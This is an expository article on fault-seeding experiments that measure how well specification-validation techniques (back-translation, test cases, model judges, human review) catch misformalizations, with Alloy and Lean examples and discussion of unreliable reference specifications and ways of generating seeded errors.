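# Fault-seeding experiments that measure how well specification validation catches errors

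## What a fault-seeding experiment on specification validation measures

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or other system meets a specification, which is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the system must do. The person writing the specification can make a mistake, and the formula can be well formed and the proof can succeed even though the formula doesn't mean what its author intended. Engineers have several methods for finding such mistakes, and a fault-seeding experiment measures how well those methods work. The experimenter plants known errors in specifications, gives the specifications to a checker (a program, a language model or a person) and counts how many errors the checker finds.

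### What a proof leaves open

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a verifier, the software that carries out the proof, confirms that the code complies. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would also pass, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Further proofs can't reveal this omission, because the verifier checks the code against the specification, not the original request.

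Experts overlook the same kind of gap. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification for a function that finds the elements two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both inputs and prohibited duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but it did not require the result to include the shared elements, so an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test exposed the omission, and changing one "if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

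Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks the specification against what people wanted. Amster and colleagues trace the distinction to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 described it as the difference between building the product right and building the right product. A system can pass verification even when its specification is wrong. All 182 defective Dafny entries in Amster and colleagues' test set pass the verifier, though they were chosen to do so and therefore don't show how often this happens in practice. The same problem applies to proposals such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which would give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on a model of the world and would be only as good as the safety specification it is derived from.

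Nobody can prove that a validation technique is reliable, because validation compares a specification with what the user intends, which exists only in the user's head. Lahiri calls the user the only oracle, meaning the only authority on the right answer. The evidence for a technique therefore has to be the share of wrong specifications it flags. Ordinary use doesn't let anyone measure that share, because when a reviewer passes a specification, nobody learns whether it was right or the reviewer missed an error. In a fault-seeding experiment, the experimenter plants the errors and so knows when a reviewer has missed one.

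### Terms

A *requirement* states something a system must do or a condition that must hold. Engineers usually write requirements first in plain English (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Requirements Formalization*). *Intent* is what the person who stated the requirement wants, whether or not the words capture it. For example, the intent behind "Remove the duplicates" could be to keep one copy of each item or to remove every item that has a duplicate.

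A *formalization* is a formula or formal statement meant to express a requirement. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines autoformalization as formalization that a computing system performs automatically; the system is now usually a language model. A *misformalization* is a well-formed formalization that means something other than what the person intended.

A misformalization can be too weak, too strict, or both. If I is the set of behaviours the user intends and F is the set the formula admits, the formalization is correct when F = I. It is too weak when F contains a behaviour outside I, like the empty list in the sorting example, and too strict when I contains a behaviour outside F. Many formulas are both. The terms "too weak" and "too strict" are safer than "sound" and "complete", which are used in opposite ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via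 Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a formula "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strict, while Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

Two numbers describe how a validation technique performs:

- detection rate = wrong formalizations flagged ÷ all wrong formalizations
- false-alarm rate = correct formalizations flagged ÷ all correct formalizations

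A detection rate or a false-alarm rate means little alone. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports both for 5,020 model-written formalizations in first-order logic. The errors were natural ones, which the model made while trying to be right. A deterministic diagnostic program flagged 95.3% of the wrong formalizations and 42.6% of the correct ones. Self-review by a language model flagged 100% of the wrong ones, but it flagged nearly everything, including 90.6% of the correct ones.

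### A running example

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) uses a small model of a university written in Alloy, a specification language that represents everything as sets and relations. The model has a set `Person` with subsets `Professor` and `Student`, a set `Course`, and a relation `enrolled` that links people to the courses they take. Importantly, the model allows a person to be both a professor and a student, or neither.

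The requirement is "Only students can be enrolled in courses". This formula expresses it correctly:

```
all p : Person | some p.enrolled implies p in Student
```

`all p : Person` means "for every person p", and the bar introduces the condition p must meet. The dot in `p.enrolled` follows the `enrolled` relation from p to the set of courses p takes. `some` means this set has at least one member. `implies` means "if … then", so the condition fails only when the left side is true and the right side is false. `in` means "belongs to". The whole formula means that anyone who takes at least one course is a student.

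Now swap the two sides of `implies`:

```
all p : Person | p in Student implies some p.enrolled
```

This means that every student takes at least one course, so it rules out a student who is taking no courses this term. It does not restrict people who are not students, so a professor may enrol freely.

The other wrong version is subtler:

```
all p : Professor | no p.enrolled
```

`no` means that the set after it is empty, so the formula means that no professor takes any course. According to Cunha and Macedo, this is the wrong answer their own students give most often, partly because some of them assume that a professor cannot also be a student. The answers come from Alloy4Fun, a teaching website that has collected thousands of attempts. The model permits professors who are students, and the requirement allows them to enrol, but the formula forbids it. The formula also allows people who are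 neither professors nor students to enrol.

The differences are easiest to see in a model that contains exactly one person.

| The one person | Correct formula | Reversed implication | Professor formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student, not a professor, who takes a course | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| A student, not a professor, who takes no course | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| A professor, not a student, who takes a course | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
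| A professor and student who takes a course | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Someone who is neither and takes a course | forbidden | allowed | allowed |

Both wrong formulas are too strict in one row and too weak in another. The professor formula gives the correct result for someone who is only a student or only a professor, the cases most likely to come to mind. It is wrong only for someone who is both or neither.

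### Ways of checking a formalization

Back-translation turns the formula into plain language and compares that text with the original requirement. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one language model writes the English without access to the requirement, so that it cannot repeat it, and a second model compares the two texts. Here the second model would compare the back-translation "no professor takes any course" with the requirement "only students can be enrolled in courses". *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a step in which a model turns the back-translation into a second formula and the system checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

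A scenario is a concrete situation that the specification should allow or forbid. Each row of the table is a scenario, and a test case is a scenario in executable form. Someone decides from the requirement whether the scenario should be allowed, then checks whether the formula gives the same result. The formula is too strict if it forbids a scenario it should allow, and too weak if it allows one it should forbid.

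To generate distinguishing examples, a program starts with several candidate formulas, some of which may be mutants, which are copies with one small change such as a swapped `implies`. The program searches for a situation that one candidate allows and another forbids, and the user decides whether it should be allowed. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, describes PICK, a tool that discards candidates that repeatedly conflict with the user's decisions. PICK can also use mutants that imitate known human misunderstandings.

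A model judge is a language model that receives the requirement and the formula together and outputs whether they match. This is the easiest technique to set up. Amster and colleagues suspect it is biased toward agreement, because a model that has just processed "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the formula as describing sorting.

In human review, a person reads the formula and decides whether it is right. Mendoza and colleagues warn that inspecting a formula in temporal logic, a notation for behaviour over time, can be as hard as writing one. Reviewers may also tend to call a specification valid whether or not it is, an affirmation bias that Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reported in *STL*.

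### The steps of the experiment

1. *Fix a reference specification.* The experimenter chooses the formalization that will count as correct, here the first of the three Alloy formulas. Every later count depends on this choice, and it can be a hard one, since only the person who stated the requirement knows the intent.

2. *Make wrong versions.* These are the seeded errors. The experimenter can alter the reference, for instance by swapping the sides of `implies`, or can reuse mistakes that people have really made. Either way each version needs a check that its meaning has changed. The formula `all p : Person | p not in Student implies no p.enrolled` looks different from the reference and means exactly the same thing. Such a version is an equivalent mutant, and a checker that accepts it has missed nothing.

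3. *Mix the wrong versions with correct ones.* Without correct items, a checker that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Some of the correct items should also carry harmless rewrites, or else a checker can do well just by noticing which formulas somebody has edited. Of the 3,234 pairs of requirement and formal statement in Amster and colleagues' set, 1,854 are correct, and 1,029 of those are rewrites that preserve the meaning. The equivalent mutant from step 2 would do this job nicely.

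4. *Apply the technique blind.* The checker gets the requirement and a formula with no hint of where the formula came from. Hints can slip in by dull routes. Amster and colleagues took the names of the entries out of their prompts because in earlier runs a name could reveal how they had built the entry.

5. *Count hits and false alarms.* A flag on a wrong formula is a hit, and a flag on a correct one is a false alarm. Suppose a model judge sees the reference, its harmless rewrite and the two wrong formulas, and flags the reversed implication and the rewrite. Its detection rate is one half, and so is its false-alarm rate, which is no better than tossing a coin.

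### Known kinds of error and unknown ones

The counts are most informative when the experimenter breaks them down by kind of error. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) reports a small experiment on a checker for plain-language requirements. The seeded errors were faults of wording, not misformalizations, but the same reasoning applies. The experimenters introduced four kinds of error into each of 36 requirements. The checker caught all 36 added escape clauses and all 36 deletions of acceptance criteria. It caught 17 of the 36 vague terms, mostly because of strict scoring, since the misses occurred where the original sentence already triggered the same warning. It caught none of the 36 added second conditions, because its rule did not cover that construction.

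Pooled, these results come to 89 out of 144, or 62%. That figure doesn't describe how the checker performed on any of the four kinds of error, and it would change if the experimenters planted them in different proportions. Amster and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own data. In two of their four formal languages, 92% and 83% of the wrong items are plain negations of the correct statement, which they consider the easiest defect to catch. A detection rate therefore depends on both the technique and the particular set of errors. Two techniques tested on the same set can be compared with some confidence for each kind of error.

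A fault-seeding experiment does not directly measure how many errors remain in a specification that nobody has tampered with. Harlan Mills's 1972 error-seeding method for computer programs can estimate that number, but only if the planted errors are about as easy to find as the natural ones, which the experiment itself cannot establish. There is reason to doubt it, because how easy an error is to find depends on who or what is looking. *AuXSpec* (2026) compares the natural errors that human reviewers found in a test set of 300 formal specification problems with those found during attempts to prove theorems about the problems. Together, the two methods found specification errors in 14 problems. Both caught the error in only 3 of these, and only one did in the other 11. The count excludes errors that both methods missed.

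## Deciding which specification counts as correct

The experiment starts from a reference specification that is assumed to be correct. If the reference misstates what the user wanted, a checker that flags the mistake is scored as raising a false alarm, and one that misses it looks accurate.

### Why there is no answer key

Lahiri argues that a program can be checked against an independent test suite, but a newly generated specification has no such standard apart from the user. Lahiri therefore recommends combining indirect signals: test cases, altered outputs that a good specification should reject, comparison with the code and its documentation, and a few well-chosen questions to the user.

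Asking the user questions comes closest to establishing what the user intended. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, shows the user a concrete test and accepts the answers "Yes", "No" and "Undef". For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", one test gives [2,2] as the expected result for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. A user who rejects this test establishes that the result should list each shared element once. But each answer settles only one point, and the user may never have thought about the case before seeing the test.

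Most experimenters can't ask the people who wrote their requirements which specification is correct, because the requirements come from textbooks, competitions and course exercises, and their writers are rarely available. The experimenters therefore choose a stand-in for the user, and every detection rate they publish is relative to that stand-in.

### Stand-ins for the user

Usually, a single expert writes one formula, which the experimenter treats as correct. But experts make mistakes. Lahiri ran automated tests on specifications that people had already labelled and found five problems the labellers had missed: three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications, the result of copy-and-paste errors. Using a single formula also penalizes correct alternatives if the experimenter requires an exact match, because one informal argument has many valid formal versions (Xu, Quan and Freitas,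 2026, *Reasoning without Gold Standards*). A program that tests two formulas for logical equivalence solves the matching problem, but it can't help if the expert misread the requirement.

A test suite replaces the reference formula with a list of cases. In the measure that Lahiri describes, a specification should accept every case in the suite and reject the same cases when their correct outputs are replaced with wrong ones. The acceptance and rejection scores both depend on which cases the suite includes. For example, the correct formula and the professor formula both pass a suite for the university model with one enrolled student and one enrolled professor who is not a student. Somebody also has to decide the right answer for each case, and if they misread the requirement, the tests will be wrong too.

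Two annotators can write the formula separately, and the experimenter can keep the items on which they agree. This catches slips, because two people seldom make the same one, but not a misreading that both share. In *AuXSpec*, every problem has two versions of the condition on the output, one written for proofs and one that a computer can run, and a proof that the two are equivalent. An expert reviewer still found 9 of 300 problems in which both versions shared a misunderstanding. Models had written one version from the other, so the two were hardly independent, but people with the same training share habits too. Another drawback of keeping only the agreed items is that it removes the requirements that people find hard to interpret.

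An experimenter can also accept several readings of a request. For "Remove the duplicates", keeping one copy of each item and dropping every item that appears more than once would both count as correct. This avoids penalizing a checker for accepting a reasonable reading, but it changes what the experiment measures. If a user wanted one copy of each item and the specification drops all copies of repeated items, the specification is wrong for that user, but the experiment counts it as correct. The list of accepted readings may also be incomplete.

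An experimenter can avoid the question of intent by starting from a formula and writing a sentence to match it. The pair is then correct unless the writer makes a mistake. For example, the formula `all p : Professor | no p.enrolled` becomes "No professor is enrolled in any course", which has a clear meaning. But real requirements start with what somebody wants, and putting that into words leaves things out. A sentence written from a formula also tends to follow the formula's structure, so a checker can match the two piece by piece.

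Xu and colleagues' results hint at how much easier such items are. They compared a model judge with human annotators on ProntoQA, a set of problems that a program generates from logical formulas, and on e-SNLI, a collection of everyday inferences with human-written explanations. The judge agreed with the annotators on 100% of ProntoQA items and 70.2% of e-SNLI items. The two collections also differ in ways other than their origin, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

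### "A professor cannot teach colleagues"

The teaching website behind the running example uses a hidden oracle. Whoever writes an exercise stores a correct formula that students can't see, and the site checks each attempt against it. The advantages are that nobody can adjust the answer afterwards and that different wordings of the same formula all pass. But students can't use the oracle to find out what a word in the exercise means.

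Cunha and Macedo grouped the wrong attempts at each requirement by meaning. The 15 requirements in the university model have an average of 137 distinct wrong meanings each. The counts range from 33 for "Only professors can teach courses" to 312 for "A professor cannot teach colleagues".

Many students seem to take "colleagues" to mean any other professor. One way to write that reading is:

```
all disj p, q : Professor | no (p.teaches & q.enrolled)
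```

Here `disj` means that p and q are different people, and `&` gives the members that two sets have in common. No professor may teach a course in which another professor is enrolled. In the hidden oracle, colleagues are professors who teach some course together, which restricts the ban:

```
all disj p, q : Professor |
  some (p.teaches & q.teaches) implies no (p.teaches & q.enrolled)
```

Suppose Ana and Ben are both professors, and Ben is also a student. Ana teaches only logic, Ben teaches only algebra, and Ben enrols in Ana's logic course. The first formula forbids this and the second allows it.

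Cunha and Macedo defend the oracle's reading as the reasonable one by appealing to the earlier requirements, which students may assume to hold. Every course has a teacher and only professors teach, so a professor must teach any course Ben enrols in. Under another requirement, professors cannot teach themselves, so the teacher must be another professor. If every other professor is a colleague, Ben may not enrol. The students' reading would thus shut all professors, even those who are also students, out of every course. Since such people should be able to enrol, Cunha and Macedo conclude that "colleagues" must mean something narrower.

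The derivation is valid, but its last premise, that a professor who is also a student can take a course, isn't guaranteed by any of the requirements. The students' reading is consistent with the requirements, although it describes an odd university. A reader would have to work out what four sentences imply together to notice the oddity, and few people do that with an ordinary word like "colleagues".

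GPT-5 also read the requirement as the students did. Cunha and Macedo ran it three times, asking each time for three situations that the requirement forbids, and all nine relied on that reading, although the prompt included the earlier requirements. Cunha and Macedo acknowledge that the requirements on which GPT-5 went wrong seem ambiguous to people too. Some of its other mistakes are clearer. For "Components cannot be their own parts", it once offered as acceptable a component A that is part of B, where B is also part of A. The wording permits this, but it is impossible for physical objects.

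"Colleagues" is mainly a test of ambiguity. A checker that compares formulas with meanings perfectly, but takes "colleagues" to mean any other professor, would flag the reference because it allows Ben to join Ana's course. The experimenter would record a false alarm, and then a miss when the checker accepted the students' formula. However, ambiguity can't explain all 312 wrong versions. Each has a distinct meaning, and a single misreading produces only one of them unless the student also makes another mistake. A requirement about the highest mark in a course has 291 wrong versions and no obviously disputed word.

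### How often references are wrong

Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have built large collections of problems paired with formal statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts examine two of these collections, miniF2F (school competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate textbook theorems). Two annotators judged each statement independently, and a third, more senior annotator settled disagreements. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. In one ProofNet item, the formal version has 11 where the problem has √11, and "degree less than 80" where the problem has "at most 80".

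These rates depend partly on convention. The annotators also counted a miniF2F statement as wrong if it included the answer and the original problem did not, which a more lenient reader might accept. In their description of the procedure, Chen and colleagues don't report how often the first two annotators agreed.

This work produced ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 labelled items for testing model judges. The best of seven judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the experts' label on 85.8% of them. The share of items labelled "incorrect" can be calculated from a judge's published scores, and for five of the seven judges it comes to about 38%. Error rates of 16.4% and 38.5% could average that high only if nearly all 859 items came from ProofNet, but ProofNet has only 371 problems. The scores and the error rates may be based on different selections of items, so the error rates are best treated as rough.

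In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) used programs to search for defects in five Lean collections and 13 of their variants. The programs produced 4,833 warnings and proved a fault for 398 of them. Some warnings, for example, flag a division whose divisor might be zero, because Lean evaluates division by zero to zero instead of treating it as undefined. Neither number gives an error rate, because the variants overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings. Of the 398 proven faults, 199 are axiom faults in ProverBench, where a file asserts something without proof and a proving program could simply cite it. Such a fault can ruin a test of provers without changing what any problem means.

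Programs of this kind find only a small fraction of the faults that experts find. In the original ProofNet, the programs proved 5 faults among 371 statements, while Chen and colleagues' experts rejected more than a third. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore also tested language models on 92 problems for which they had labels from community reports and corrected versions. For each problem, the model had to decide which of six types of error were present. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. These figures and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply that it raised a false alarm in about half of the cases where an error type was absent.

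The results below are F1 scores by type. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Error type in Ammanamanchi and colleagues | What is wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition mismatch | The formal version uses the wrong mathematical concept | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Specification error | It leaves out a condition or part of the task | 0.51 | 0.48 |
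| Quantifier or indexing mismatch | "For all" and "there is" are in the wrong order, or counting starts at the wrong number | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Domain mismatch | It uses the wrong kind of number or object | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Problem statement error | The original problem is itself faulty | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Formalization error | It mistranslates something | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Both models did worst on plain mistranslation and faulty source problems. When the source is faulty, it is also unclear which formalization counts as correct. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the solution should be u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. A formalization that follows the problem's wording exactly would therefore not express the intended result.

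Auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' leading example of a missing condition is a ProofNet theorem about linear maps that doesn't require the space V to be finite-dimensional. They mistakenly write that the theorem needs this condition. The proof only requires that one subspace of V have a complement, and every subspace of every vector space has one given the axiom of choice, which is standard in Lean. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's. Whether it counts as a wrong reference depends on whether the experimenter wants the textbook's exact claim or any true theorem that covers it.

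Program specifications can still contain errors after passing automated checks. All 300 test problems in *AuXSpec* had passed their test cases and several model judges, but expert review and proof attempts then led to corrections in 22 of them (7.3%). The review also covered the implementations, so some of the 22 may not have had errors in the specification. One author did the expert review, so the count includes only problems with errors that one careful reader or the proof attempts found.

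### What wrong references do to a false-alarm rate

Wrong references can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two proving programs 20 problems with faults that made them unprovable, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one program solved 3 and the other 2. Faults that make a statement too easy to prove raise scores instead. The provers' success rates fell when the researchers switched from ProofNet to a corrected version without its weakened statements.

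In a fault-seeding experiment, the damage falls mainly on the false-alarm rate, and simple arithmetic gives its size. Let e be the share of "correct" references that are really wrong, d the checker's true detection rate and f its true false-alarm rate. The experimenter counts every flag on a reference as a false alarm, so

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − e) × f + e × d

This assumes that the checker catches accidental errors in references as often as seeded ones. The table applies the formula to two imaginary checkers, each with a true false-alarm rate of 5%. The values of e are the error rates from *AuXSpec*, miniF2F and ProofNet.

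| Share of references that are wrong | Measured rate, checker that detects 90% | Measured rate, checker that detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 7.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| 16.4% | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| 38.5% | 37.7% | 14.6% |

The better checker looks worse in every row but the first. A perfect checker, with d = 100% and f = 0%, would have a measured false-alarm rate of exactly e. Someone who chose between the two checkers by this measured rate would pick the one that misses most errors.

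A wrong reference affects the detection rate less, because changing it usually produces another wrong version. Occasionally the change repairs the reference. If "less than 80" had been the only fault in the ProofNet item, a program that seeds errors by replacing "less than" with "at most" would have produced the correct statement and labelled it wrong.

### Judging without a reference

Xu and colleagues try to judge correctness without a reference. They split it into four questions that can be answered piece by piece: whether every symbol stands for a concept in the source or a library definition, whether every formal statement means the same as its source sentence, whether every claim in the source appears in the formal text, and whether the conclusion follows. A language model checks each one, and four more checks use the proving program's output to test whether the formal text is well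 formed. If any check fails or stays undecided, a model revises the part at fault, for up to five rounds.

All of the model's checks can be wrong, so Xu and colleagues work out what happens when one adds another fallible check. Let w be the share of problems for which the process returns a wrong formalization that passed every check, and c the share for which it returns a correct one that passed. On these results, the new check has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, which is one minus its detection rate. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new share of wrong results, w′, has these limits:

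m × w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c × f

The lower limit holds because the process still outputs the wrong results that the new check misses. The upper limit allows for the new check rejecting a correct formalization, after which the process continues to a later draft that may be wrong and pass. With w = 10%, c = 70%, f = 10% and m = 40%, the new share of wrong results lies between 4% and 17%, so an extra check can make the results worse. In practice, a new check also changes the feedback and therefore the drafts, which the inequality does not account for.

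A second theorem is that revision can spoil a correct first draft only if some check has wrongly rejected it. Human annotators found that a check had rejected a correct first draft in 24% of the e-SNLI problems they annotated. Over the whole process, revision corrected 16% of the problems and spoiled 8%.

Using the inequality requires knowing f and m, which both depend on which formalizations are correct. Xu and colleagues had people annotate a sample to find out, so the method still relies on human judgement. The annotation can't be done once and reused across datasets, because the check on individual statements missed 73.3% of the unfaithful ones in ProofNet and 9.8% in miniF2F, even though it agreed with the annotators on more than 90% of items in both. The method reduces the number of items that people have to label, but testing it still requires a reference.

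### A procedure for fixing the reference

Two annotators who know the notation each write a formula for every requirement. They work from the requirement and its context, without seeing each other's formulas or the output of any technique under test. They also note each assumption they have to make.

A program then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent, given the requirements already in force. For "A professor cannot teach herself", one annotator might write `all p : Professor | no (p.teaches & p.enrolled)` and the other might use `Person` in place of `Professor`. These formulas differ on their own, because only the second restricts people who teach without being professors, but they are equivalent once "Only professors can teach courses" is in force. Alloy searches only models up to a chosen size, so the experimenter should report that size.

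If the formulas differ, the program produces a situation that one formula allows and the other forbids. An adjudicator, ideally the person who wrote the requirement, decides whether the situation should be allowed and records why. If one annotator made a mistake, the other annotator's formula becomes the reference. If both formulas are defensible, the item goes into a separate group of ambiguous requirements, with its own detection and false-alarm rates. "A professor cannot teach colleagues" belongs in this group because of the case of Ben and the logic course.

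Ambiguous items are still useful if the experimenter runs each one twice, first with the original sentence and then with a version that spells out the intended reading, such as "A professor cannot teach another professor with whom she teaches a course". If a checker fails only on the original, it has trouble interpreting the sentence. If it fails on both, it has trouble comparing a formula with a meaning, which is what the experiment is meant to measure.

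Two annotators can still share a misreading, so after the experiment the adjudicator should recheck every reference that any technique flagged and a random sample of the rest. Checking only one technique's flags would bias the corrected labels in that technique's favour. The published results should include the number of disagreements before adjudication and the exact version of the reference set. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F, and papers often don't specify which one they used.

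## Producing the seeded errors

Once every requirement has a reference, the experimenter needs wrong versions of each one. A program can make them by editing the reference according to fixed rules, a language model can write them, or the experimenter can collect formulas that people got wrong by accident. Rules give the most control over what is wrong with each version. Accidental errors are more realistic, but the experimenter can't choose which ones people make.

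### Mechanical rules

Each rule makes one small edit to a formula. In the university model, "Courses must have teachers" becomes

```
all c : Course | some p : Person | c in p.teaches
```

which means that for every course there is somebody who teaches it. Swapping the two quantifiers gives

```
some p : Person | all c : Course | c in p.teaches
```

The formula now requires one person to teach every course, so it rules out a university where Ana teaches only logic and Ben teaches only algebra.

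Dropping a hypothesis also tends to make a formula too strict. The reference formula for "Only students can be enrolled in courses" requires anyone who takes at least one course to be a student. Without the condition about taking a course, it becomes `all p : Person | p in Student`, which requires everybody to be a student. Reversing the implication in the same reference formula produces the formula from the running example that requires every student to take a course.

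A rule can change a bound. "Students work on at most one project per course" is

```
all s : Student, c : Course | #(s.projects & c.projects) =< 1
```

where `#` counts the members of a set and `=<` means "at most". Changing 1 to 2 lets a student work on two projects for the same course. Changing `=<` to `<` bars students from all course projects.

Changing a type changes what a variable ranges over. If `all p : Person` becomes `all p : Professor` in the enrolment formula, someone who is neither a professor nor a student may enrol.

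When rules generate the errors, the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) used rules for the main part of DriftBench, a test set of Lean statements, so that every label would be unambiguous. In their experience, a language model asked for a faulty version often produces nonsense or a statement with several errors.

One of their examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) For a nonempty compact set K and a function f that is continuous on K, the conclusion is

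∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)

If a rule drops "nonempty", the statement becomes false, because the empty set has no point at which f could reach a maximum. If a rule swaps the quantifiers, the conclusion becomes that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three versions as well formed.

A weakness of rules is that the errors they produce depend on how somebody happened to write the reference. The students' most common wrong answer to the enrolment exercise, `all p : Professor | no p.enrolled`, takes several edits to reach from the reference. But the reference could equally well have been

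```
all p : Person - Student | no p.enrolled
```

which means that nobody outside the set of students takes a course. Replacing `Person - Student` with `Professor` then gives the students' answer in one edit. An experimenter who relies on rules should therefore apply them to several equivalent versions of each reference.

### Errors written by a language model

A language model can work from the meaning of a requirement as well as from its symbols. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors in Lean statements from a list of 28 kinds, which they drew up after reading about 2,000 faulty formalizations. The list has three parts:

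- Semantic errors change the mathematical content. For example, a problem asks for a minimum and the formal version gives only a lower bound, or "infinitely many numbers have this property" turns into "every number has it".
- Constraint errors misstate the conditions, for instance by omitting the assumption that a variable is positive or starting a sum at the wrong index.
- Implementation errors come from the way Lean computes. On natural numbers Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a statement that looks right on paper can mean something else.

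If an error fits several kinds, a fixed order of priority decides its label.

Wang and colleagues started with 17,825 pairs of a sentence and a formal statement, which they assumed were correct. For each pair, the model picked the kinds of error that could apply and wrote one wrong version for each kind. Of the 70,832 wrong versions, 56,673 (80%) compiled. The same model then compared the versions that compiled with the originals and labelled them again, and 52,521 passed this check.

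Lean experts also judged whether the model had chosen a suitable error and actually introduced it, and they said yes in 188 of 240 judgements (78.3%). Two experts judged 38 of the versions and agreed on 32. Experts accepted 207 of 240 results (86.2%) from the relabelling step. A separate spot check found the right label on 196 of 200 items, but the lower figures are safer to rely on because they come from more judgements and a described procedure, with two experts on some items.

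Missing premises make up 13.8% of the planted errors, while only 58 items confuse integration with differentiation. This mix depends on which errors the model identified as possible to plant in each statement, so it may differ from how often people or models make them by accident, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reflecting natural patterns.

Wang and colleagues compared their model-written errors with errors made by six mechanical rules, such as changing a constant or negating an equality. A detector trained on the rule-made errors found only 5.3% of the errors in the FormalRx test set, while one trained on the model-written errors found 83.6%. Qwen3-8B, the base model for their main detector, found 87.3% before any such training, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about two thirds of the correct statements. Wang and colleagues conclude that the detector trained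 on rule-made errors had learned to detect superficial traces of editing. The comparison favours their own method, because the test errors came from the same process as the model-written training errors. It still shows that a detector trained on one source of seeded errors may not work well on another.

Another approach is to alter the requirement and then produce a formula from the altered version. In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) did this with programs instead of formulas. They hid one word at a time in the written description of what a program should do (its "intent"), had the language model BERT fill the gap, and had GPT-3.5 write a program from the altered description. For comparison, they also made mutants of the original programs by replacing pieces of code.

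One mutant subsumes another if every test that exposes the first also exposes the second. On 29 small Java programs, the code mutants did not subsume 55% of the intent-based mutants, which came from altered descriptions, so tests that catch every code mutant could still miss any one of these. Syntactic mutation also wasted more effort, since only 27.6% of the code mutants compiled, compared with 91% of the intent-based mutants.

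The method would transfer easily to specifications. An experimenter could change "Only students can be enrolled in courses" to "Only professors can be enrolled in courses", have a model formalize the new sentence, and pair the resulting formula with the original one. This imitates the error of someone who misread the requirement. Some substitutions, such as "may" for "can", wouldn't change the meaning. Hamidi and colleagues also show only that their mutants differ from syntactic ones, not that they resemble the errors programmers make.

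### Errors that people made by themselves

Alloy4Fun, the teaching website behind the running example, has the largest collection of human errors discussed here. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), Jovanovic and Sullivan analysed 97,755 submissions to 183 exercises from 2019 to 2023. They removed submissions that were empty, changed the model's structure or changed only its display settings, which left 93,283. Of these, 25.4% were correct, 29.3% did not compile, and 45.3% compiled but had the wrong meaning.

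Many of the wrong submissions are the same mistake in different notation. Jovanovic and Sullivan used the Alloy Analyzer, which searches for examples and counterexamples, to test which submissions were logically equivalent. The 42,271 wrong submissions had 10,738 distinct meanings, about four submissions for each. Cunha and Macedo grouped submissions in the same way and kept the most frequent wording of each wrong meaning. This gives 2,052 wrong formulas for the university model, 161 of them for "Only students can be enrolled in courses".

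Drawing one formula from each group gives a slip made by one student the same weight as the most common misunderstanding. Drawing submissions at random preserves the natural proportions but includes later attempts, which are partly reactions to hints. After each wrong attempt, the site shows the student a situation in which the attempt and the hidden formula differ, and nobody gets such hints when writing a real specification. The site records which submission each attempt was derived from, so an experimenter can keep only first attempts.

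Alloy4Fun users are mostly beginners, but people with more experience make mistakes too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for describing how things change over time. `G(x)` means that x always holds, `F(x)` that x holds now or at some later time, and `X(x)` that x holds in the next state. `x U y` means that y holds now or later and x holds until then.

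Students translating English into LTL got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before got 28% wrong. Greenman and colleagues sorted the mistakes into a code book of 11 tags, each with examples of the expected formula and what someone wrote instead. In a final test on 28 formulas, two people who applied the tags independently agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

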